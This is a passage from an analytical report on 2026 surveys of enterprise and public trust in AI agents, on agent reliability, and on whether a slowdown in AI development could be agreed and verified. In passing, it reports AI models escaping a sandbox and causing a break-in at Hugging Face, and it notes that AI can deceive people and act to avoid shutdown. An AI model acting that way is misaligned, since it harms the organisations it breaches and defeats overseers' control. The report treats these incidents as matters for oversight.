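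Even the August figure overstates what agents were doing at the time. Only 32% of these organisations already allowed unreviewed changes, and they limited this to specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were still preparing to do so. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Both samples were small. VentureBeat surveyed 108 enterprises in July, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), and 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. Each month's sample was a separate group of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. With random samples of this size, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points and would probably be real, but volunteer groups can differ by more than that. The results suggest a change among VentureBeat's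 respondents, but they can't measure one across all companies.

The August group included more people with the final say over buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but this can't explain the fall. In July, 88% of these buyers favored unreviewed changes, a higher share than among all respondents, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. By August, support among these buyers had fallen to 61%.

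The timing of the change fits the disclosures about agents under test, which began on July 21 and continued into early August, but Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause. Some July respondents may also have answered after the news broke. The dates rule out only a reaction to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came in September.

Companies' own failures are another possible cause. In June, half of 157 enterprises had shipped an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). In July, 49% reported such a failure that customers could see. The figure rose to 61% in August, but that survey counted only organisations that test agents before deployment, and the earlier surveys may not have had this restriction. Failures don't reliably make companies cautious, however. Renascence reports that in July, companies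 that had suffered one were moving faster than others to take people out of deployment decisions. The disclosures may well have made some companies more careful, but a single drop between two small samples isn't enough evidence that they did.

The companies that wanted to keep human approval did not seem to be planning to spend much more on it. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled over the same month, from 31% to 59%. Companies appear to want more automated testing but still want people to make the final decision. If agents produce more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have less time for each change.

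Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions. In July 2025, a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes alone, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. In November 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own. The difference between these figures doesn't measure growth in trust, because an agent that sorts receipts can act on its own without going near a core process. And since 87% pointed to problems with approval and control, many of these companies had evidently given agents freedom before they were satisfied with the controls.

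People who work with the technology report a similar mixture. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that workplace use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but that most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

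In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of business leaders expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Yet 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. Deloitte sells advice on reorganising work around agents, and such leaders have often been wrong about how fast their own companies will change.

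### Cancelled projects and growing use

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) lists unclear value and poor governance among Gartner's reasons. The deadline is a year away, and the surveys published since the forecast don't count cancelled projects in a way that would test it.

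Companies commonly shut down agents. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, which sells communications software, in which 74% of large enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent they had already deployed. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gartner's much lower forecast, because Gartner forecast a share of projects, while Sinch counted companies with at least one failure. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that its average respondent had 28 agents deployed. If 74% of companies with that many agents each shut down one, less than 3% of all the companies' agents would be shut down. A rollback can also be temporary.

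Rollbacks were more common, at 81%, among companies with mature governance. The most likely reason is that these companies can tell when an agent fails. A company that has never switched off an agent may have excellent agents, or it may not be monitoring them. Sinch also found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than governance or spending did, but Sinch sells that infrastructure, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

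Evidence on AI projects in general is consistent with Gartner's forecast. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported in November that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. But that figure covers all kinds of AI, and a firm that drops one project out of twenty counts the same as one that drops them all.

Meanwhile, companies kept adding agents. KPMG found that 62% of large enterprises were deploying them, according to Blake, and Jitterbit's average respondent expected to go from 28 agents to 40 by the end of the year. In Sinch's survey, 98% of companies were increasing their investment in AI. These findings are consistent with Gartner's, because a company that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six more agents.

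Companies may end more agent projects over cost than over mistrust. Blake reports that 93% of the large enterprises in KPMG's survey were over budget, and cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents use five to 30 times as much computing as chatbot queries. A safe agent can still cost more than its work is worth, so the number of cancelled projects reveals little about how far companies trust agents to act alone unless the reason for each cancellation is also recorded.

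### Letting AI shop and bank

Consumers have less evidence than companies about how well an agent works, since few people test one before giving it a payment card. The consulting firm EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 countries and territories for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). Sixteen percent said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Ten percent had let an agent buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, and 11% had let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks.

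These are large numbers for a technology that most people had not heard of two years earlier, but they probably include some weaker forms of delegation. For example, 9% said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, up from 5% the year before. Driverless taxis run in a limited number of cities, so some of those people may have meant a car with driver assistance. Similarly, someone whose banking app moves spare change into savings might say that AI manages their money. EY also didn't report how much people let AI spend, and ordering more dishwasher tablets takes much less trust than booking a holiday.

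EY gave every market equal weight, so Denmark counts as much as India, and the results for India, China, Brazil and Japan represent only people with internet access. The 16% is therefore not a share of the world's population either.

When EY asked people what they would prefer, they seemed more willing to give AI control when the stakes were low. While 36% would like AI to apply discounts at the checkout automatically, only 19% wanted it to do their household shopping by itself, and 14% wanted it to make investment decisions that way. For investments, 53% preferred AI as an assistant and 33% did not want it involved at all.

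EY argues that people already let AI act for them more than their stated distrust would suggest, and that companies should prepare for autonomy to spread quickly. EY sells consulting to companies, so it would profit if they took this advice. Its evidence about behaviour is also self-reported, from a survey. That behaviour may not conflict with the distrust, since seven in ten respondents thought human oversight essential and only about one in six had let AI act without it.

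Experience with AI and willingness to delegate to it seem to go together. In what EY calls "Pioneer Markets", 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 11% in "Lagging" markets. Part of that gap is circular, because EY used the share of autonomous users to decide which markets were pioneers. But EY did not sort markets by training, and 36% of people in the pioneer group had received significant training or education about AI, compared with 15% in the lagging group. Training may make people more comfortable with delegation, or people who already like AI may be the ones who sign up for training.

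Workers, too, use agents they don't fully trust. The pollster YouGov surveyed American and British workers for Pegasystems, which sells automation software. ITPro's *Workers are warming to agentic AI, but concerns over accuracy linger* reports that nearly six in ten used agents every day, while a third worried about the quality of AI-generated work and four in ten were uncomfortable submitting it. The benefits they named included quick meeting summaries and less time searching for information. A worker can read a summary before relying on it, so this kind of daily use requires little trust in an agent acting alone.

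### How often agents finish the job

Whether people should trust agents more depends partly on how often the agents succeed. OpenAI has published estimates for tasks delegated by its own researchers, who know the technology far better than most customers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over that period, so the gains may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

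Success varied much more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A company that knew only the 46% average would give agents too little freedom in some jobs and too much in others.

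Some of the other 54% of tasks succeeded after a person helped. In its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the September results left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents tend to fail in ways that are hard to spot, this omission would make them look better than they are.

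OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their average daily peak, which leaves little time to watch any one of them. When a survey posed a hypothetical trade to 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

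This kind of trust doesn't require high reliability. A researcher who gets a useless result can discard it and start another agent, and OpenAI pays for the wasted computing. Most companies would be less tolerant of errors from an agent that answers their customers. OpenAI also wants to show that its agents are useful, although a company concerned only with advertising probably would not have published the 25% figure.

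Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, which left a person in control of the step that could have affected others.

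Outside the AI labs, tests of complete jobs give lower scores than tests of isolated skills. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether the maintainers of a software project could accept an agent's code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score in the October results, 45.5%. A solution that breaks an essential requirement gets zero and the others get partial credit, so the score isn't the share of tasks completed. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that models struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. For example, a shop owner may have no written rule against emailing customers at night, but would expect a new employee to know not to do it.

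The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work by giving agents real computer-based projects to complete, from fields such as architecture, product design and video game development. When the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched it in late 2025, the best agent could fully automate only 2.5% of projects. That result is more than a year old and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it is poor evidence of what agents can do now. It did show that an agent could score highly on narrow tests yet almost never deliver a finished project that a client would pay for.

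### Small errors over many steps

Agents do better on isolated skills than on whole jobs partly because errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing a 30-step task without a mistake is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so it would fail nearly half of such tasks.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
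|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The table also shows why agents can improve quickly at long tasks. If OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks had 30 steps each, a small rise in reliability per step, from about 95.2% to 97.4%, would have been enough to double the agents' success rate from 23% to 46%.

Unlike the agent in this model, real agents can detect and fix their own mistakes. A programming agent that runs its code and gets an error message, for example, can try again. If the agent in the example fixed half of its errors, its reliability per step would rise to 99% and its success rate over 30 steps to 74%. If it fixed nine out of ten, it would succeed about 94% of the time.

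Errors also come in clusters. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every later step wrong, while one that understands them may make no mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 20% of the steps wrong on the one task in ten that has confusing instructions, and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is still 2% per step, but about 90% of tasks would succeed. Clustering also has a downside, since copies of one agent tend to fail together.

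OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the model. If a four-to-eight-hour task has twice as many steps as a two-to-four-hour one, completing it is like completing two shorter tasks in a row. Agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks, so the model predicts a success rate of about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. For March, the model predicts about 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. Success therefore falls with task length, but considerably more slowly than it would if errors were independent and never corrected. Self-correction probably explains some of the difference. Researchers may also reserve long assignments for the kinds of work that agents do well.

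A well-timed check by a person can make an agent more likely to succeed. In the 30-step example, a person who checked the work after step 15 and repaired every error would raise the chance of success from 55% to 74%, because only errors in the last 15 steps could then spoil the result. This takes one check instead of 30, but it works only if the person finds the errors and the agent hasn't already done anything irreversible.

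The model also counts every error equally, though companies should consider how much harm each error could do. An agent that succeeds at 46% of research tasks can be worth using if somebody reads the results and a failure wastes only computing time. But even a 99% success rate may be too low to let an agent change a live payment system alone if the failures include charging customers twice.

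## What does the public want?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want developers to meet safety standards. Far fewer choose a complete stop when pollsters also offer a slower pace or strict rules. It is harder to tell what people want from agents, because most polls are about AI in general.

The polls also differ in quality. Some pollsters recruit people at random, by phone or by post, while others use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five randomly recruited surveys and leaves out opt-in ones because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

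### Is AI moving too fast?

In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people from a randomly recruited panel (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; *Methodology*, 2026). In May, the figure was 71% in a poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel. In late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in a poll of 2,140 randomly recruited adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

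| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–23 | Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| May 9–11 | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The answer options probably explain the apparent six-point fall in YouGov's figure over three weeks. In early May everyone chose one of the three answers, but in the next poll 12% did not. Among those who did, 74% thought AI was moving too quickly, so opinion may not have softened at all. For the same reason, Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% don't show that opinion stayed the same between February and September.

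These questions also don't show what people want. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a law, a slower pace or just fewer chatbots in their child's school.

### Stopping, slowing down or regulating

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The polling firm Verasight funded and ran a survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 67% favoured pausing work on AI able to beat people at most tasks until regulation was stronger, while 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. The question presented the pause as a proposal from "some experts" and mentioned no drawback, which probably raised support.

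The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from September and October 2025. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so at least a third must have supported both, even though the two are incompatible. They also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, and they rated risks that included human extinction. The survey also covered benefits such as curing diseases, but it gave people much more to worry about than an ordinary poll does.

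The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) made people choose. It polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, and set most policies against their strongest objection. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is a pause in all but name. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
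- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory safety standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

Support for the same pause was therefore 63% or 21% of voters, depending on the alternatives offered. Most of the 63% apparently preferred rules to a halt. However, the standards in the question sounded very good, since they would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. Supporters of a pause doubt that any current standard could keep AI from evading control, and pollsters didn't ask voters whether they shared that doubt.

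AIPI got a very different result when it asked voters to agree or disagree with single statements, with 82% agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially if they hear no drawbacks. The statement is also narrower than the ban, which would stop any system stronger than today's.

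Many people choose a slowdown when polls offer that option. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Mentioning a drawback of caution doesn't seem to put many people off. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China. But slower progress is only a small drawback to people who already think AI is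 moving too fast.

### Who should have the final say

Few Americans want AI to make serious decisions about people by itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. It asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and who gets medical treatment first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. Some would let AI help if a person made the decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population, and support for unsupervised AI decisions was so low that modest errors would not change the conclusion.

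People want a human involved even when AI is more accurate. For the March release of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% would rely on a human alone and 3% would rely on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. It may also be common sense, because a doctor and an AI tool can catch different mistakes, and respondents weren't told that a second opinion would cost anything.

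Neither survey covered the everyday chores that companies sell agents for. A mistake in a grocery order does far less harm than a bad parole decision, which can keep someone in prison for years. EY's respondents were more willing to hand over small purchases than investments, so people probably don't want to approve everything an agent does. But the surveys suggest strong support for human approval when a decision could change somebody's life.

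### Did the July incidents change opinion?

The best evidence of a change in public opinion would be a pollster getting different answers to the same question before and after the break-in at Hugging Face became news. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, a day after it described another model's escape from a sandbox, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Few pollsters have published answers to the same question from both before and after July 21.

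In a March phone poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 53% in September, and 34% expected more good than harm in both months. If the two samples were about the same size, the polls could have missed a change of less than about five points, but they rule out a large one. The big rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025.

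The share of people who thought AI was moving too quickly also barely changed in YouGov's polls. It was 65% at the start of June and 63% in a poll of 1,559 adult citizens that began four days after OpenAI's announcement (YouGov, 2026), though some respondents may not have heard the news yet. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports results from a later poll, held September 18 to 21. By then people could also have read about the German wiki and heard the heads of the leading labs call for a slowdown, so a rise in September would not isolate the effect of the July news.

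A Pew survey published on September 16 found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Roser gives the interview dates as June 22 to 28, before the disclosure, so Pew's results can't yet show how the public reacted to it.

In the Rutgers survey, which ran both before and after July 21, 30% of Americans felt angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. The anger could have grown at any time in those roughly 20 months.

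None of this shows a clear jump, but opinion can move quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a survey, with 1,241 people who took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The second wave ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%. The prospect of a data centre nearby seems to have shifted opinion more in four months than a break-in at a company many people had never heard of.

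Much of the reason may be that people have not heard of the incident. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on small groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script backed its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotes with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

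Focus groups can't show how many Americans would react this way. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. Still, the contrast between the rounds suggests that a real incident persuades people who distrust warnings from executives.

Hearing about Hugging Face may not change what people want the government to do. Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Someone may already want a kill switch because of jobs or children's safety.

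### What people worry about

Job losses are near the top of most lists of public concerns about AI. In May, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). People are less worried about their own jobs. In March, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would probably mean fewer jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, is an exception. He told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

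Many people also distrust the companies. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Voters in AIPI's survey preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Many people don't have much faith in politicians either. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI and that 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling it.

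Objections to data centres are mostly practical. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 72% of people who opposed one in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Many of these opponents might accept a data centre that ran on cheap power and made no noise, though this would not make AI agents any safer.

People also worry about losing control of AI, but the share who do depends on how the question is worded. In September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. When YouGov asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. When Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents and 52% about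 humans using AI to do harm, which even perfect sandboxing of agents would not address.

Most of these people do not reject AI altogether. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 69% expected it to harm privacy and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, but 57% thought it would be good for medical research and only 16% thought it would be bad.

### Why use and worry rise together

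By summer 2026, 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, according to Rutgers. Half still described themselves as worried, as did 48% of those who used AI every day.

One explanation is that people don't always use AI because they like it. Almost a third of workers told the researchers that their job required it, and employees who have to use a chatbot can easily resent it. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the study, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

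People are also more optimistic about AI's effects on themselves than on the economy. In YouGov's survey at the start of June, 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, while 17% expected mostly good effects on the economy and 41% mostly bad ones. Someone who uses an agent to write a report can see how useful it is without learning who will lose work because of it.

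Heavy users feel better about AI overall than non-users do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% expected a good effect and 54% a bad one. YouGov (2026) found in March that most people who had never used AI expected it to harm society. But Annenberg found almost no difference on privacy, which 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm.

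It is less clear whether using AI makes people more positive about it or people who are already positive use it more. AI use also isn't rising in every survey. In Annenberg's, the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two waves.

People who know more about AI aren't clearly less worried about it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 72% of the people who knew most about AI's abilities thought the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 56% of those who knew least. This is partly circular, because the quiz used to sort them gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The well-informed group was also more enthusiastic about the benefits.

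### Party, age and country

Republicans are now more confident than Democrats that AI will act in the public interest, a reversal since late 2024. According to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident then, compared with 44% and 56% by summer 2026. Overall confidence barely changed, so the national average doesn't show this shift. Liberals have also become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who worried rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

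The most likely cause is that a Republican president has embraced AI and opposed a slowdown, since people often follow their party's leaders. The gap is much smaller on questions about rules. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In AIPI's survey, 86% of all voters wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems, and the two parties were only five points apart.

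Polls disagree on whether younger or older people view AI more negatively. In AIPI's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov also found younger adults more hopeful. But Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults, and AP-NORC and Annenberg also found younger people more negative than older people.

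AIPI and YouGov use opt-in panels, while the other three recruit at random. Young people who sign up to answer online surveys for money may be unusually fond of technology, which would explain the contradiction. The questions also differ, so this isn't certain, but the polls that recruit at random deserve more weight. If they are right, young people are among the least happy about AI, even though they are the most familiar with it.

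Almost all of these polls are American, and an American majority for a slowdown is poor evidence that the public in India or Brazil would want one. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. People in fast-growing economies may be more likely to link new technology with rising incomes, although that is only a guess.

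### What support for a pause leaves open

A poll can show how many people favour a pause without showing how much they care about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the people who expected extinction did not name AI.

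It may be unfair to say they don't care. Some probably chose "likely" without much thought, and others may feel that voting won't help. Theusch, the truck driver, said he couldn't control what happened. Either way, a politician who opposed a pause in June 2026 had little reason to fear losing votes over it. This could change, since 74% of the voters in AIPI's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

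Pollsters also rarely ask what people would give up. Verasight's question included no tradeoff. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, but nobody asked people who held both views how many years they would wait for a cure. Matthew Barnett's case against delay depends on that tradeoff, so these polls can't show whether the public would side with him. A better question would specify a sacrifice, such as medicines arriving five years later, and vary its size to find the point at which support for a pause falls sharply.

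It is also unclear which activity people want to stop, and for how long. Verasight asked about AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, AIPI about anything more powerful than today's systems, and Quinnipiac about "powerful AI systems", which could include some already on sale. Verasight's pause would end once stronger regulations were in place, which might take a year, while the Future of Life Institute's would last until advanced AI was proven safe, which might never happen. The institute's survey came closest to asking about agents, because it described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals. But these were future systems as skilled as human experts, and the pollsters didn't ask whether people wanted to stop the agents they could already use.

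## Could a slowdown be agreed and enforced, and would it be worth the cost?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but a slowdown would last only if rival companies and countries kept to it. The difficulty of getting them to do so depends on what a developer would do if it knew the others had slowed down. Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each would cheat even if the others kept to the slowdown. In some of their own statements, the companies describe an easier problem, in which each would cheat only for fear that another would.

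### Two versions of the race

In the tables below, developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is how well A does and the second is how well B does. The numbers are invented.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down won't help, because each side would gain by breaking it, but a large enough penalty would. Breaking the promise while the other side keeps it gains 1 point, so if inspectors caught every violation, any penalty above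 1 point would be enough. If they caught one violation in four, the penalty would have to be above 4.

In an assurance game, each developer would rather slow down if the other does:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still races if it expects B to race, so the two can get stuck racing and score 2 each. But getting out doesn't require anyone to be punished. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident A needs to be. If slowing down alone scored -2 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 80% sure that B would slow down too.

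A pact is harder to trust when more developers are involved. If six companies signed one and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 53%.

The two games differ in whether a developer would rather overtake a rival that has slowed down or slow down with it, and most public statements don't make that preference clear. For example, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the July letter as arguing that no single company or country can slow things down alone, which is true in both tables.

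In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. The report also warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead, and that sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. The two passages are consistent if Anthropic thinks it would keep a pact but some of its rivals would not. Its statement is weak evidence that it would keep one, though, because nobody can yet verify a slowdown and a company that planned to cheat could just as easily say the same thing.

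The companies' actions are slightly better evidence. Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and neither waited for a rival to match it. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, both would have carried on. But these delays were short, and OpenAI needed to repair its own security. A year's delay would put a much bigger lead at stake. If AI begins to build its own successors, even a few months' lead might become permanent, and companies that now prefer to slow down together could come to prefer cheating.

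The first table seems more accurate for countries. *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (Collins, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that would race even if China had stopped.

### What inspectors would count

The parties to a pact need something to measure. Computing power is the most obvious choice because it depends on physical chips. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Because access to chips can be controlled, they are also a natural thing to count under a treaty.

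Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could tell what the chips were doing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity. A training run would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. With 100,000 chips it would take less than three days, so inspectors who came once a month could miss the entire run. They would need continuous records and a way to distinguish training from serving customers, which uses many of the same machines. A fixed limit would also become less restrictive as developers learned to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

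Releases are much easier to watch, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. But a limit on releases would not cover unreleased models, which matter most to people worried about self-improvement. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The third option is to limit the use of AI in AI research. This addresses the fears of the July letter's signatories most directly, but it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's estimate that Claude writes more than 80% of its code is conservative, because the company's system for attributing code has gaps. If Anthropic can't say exactly how much of its own code Claude wrote, inspectors would have trouble enforcing a cap of, say, 50%. They could more easily check whether a particular model was used at all, because a company can log every request to a model. Amodei's waiting period before a new model can be used to help build the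 next one requires only this simpler check.

### How anyone would notice cheating

Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance, which is a higher standard. A whistleblower who reports a secret training run has detected a violation, but verifying a pause would require each developer to confirm that all the others had stopped.

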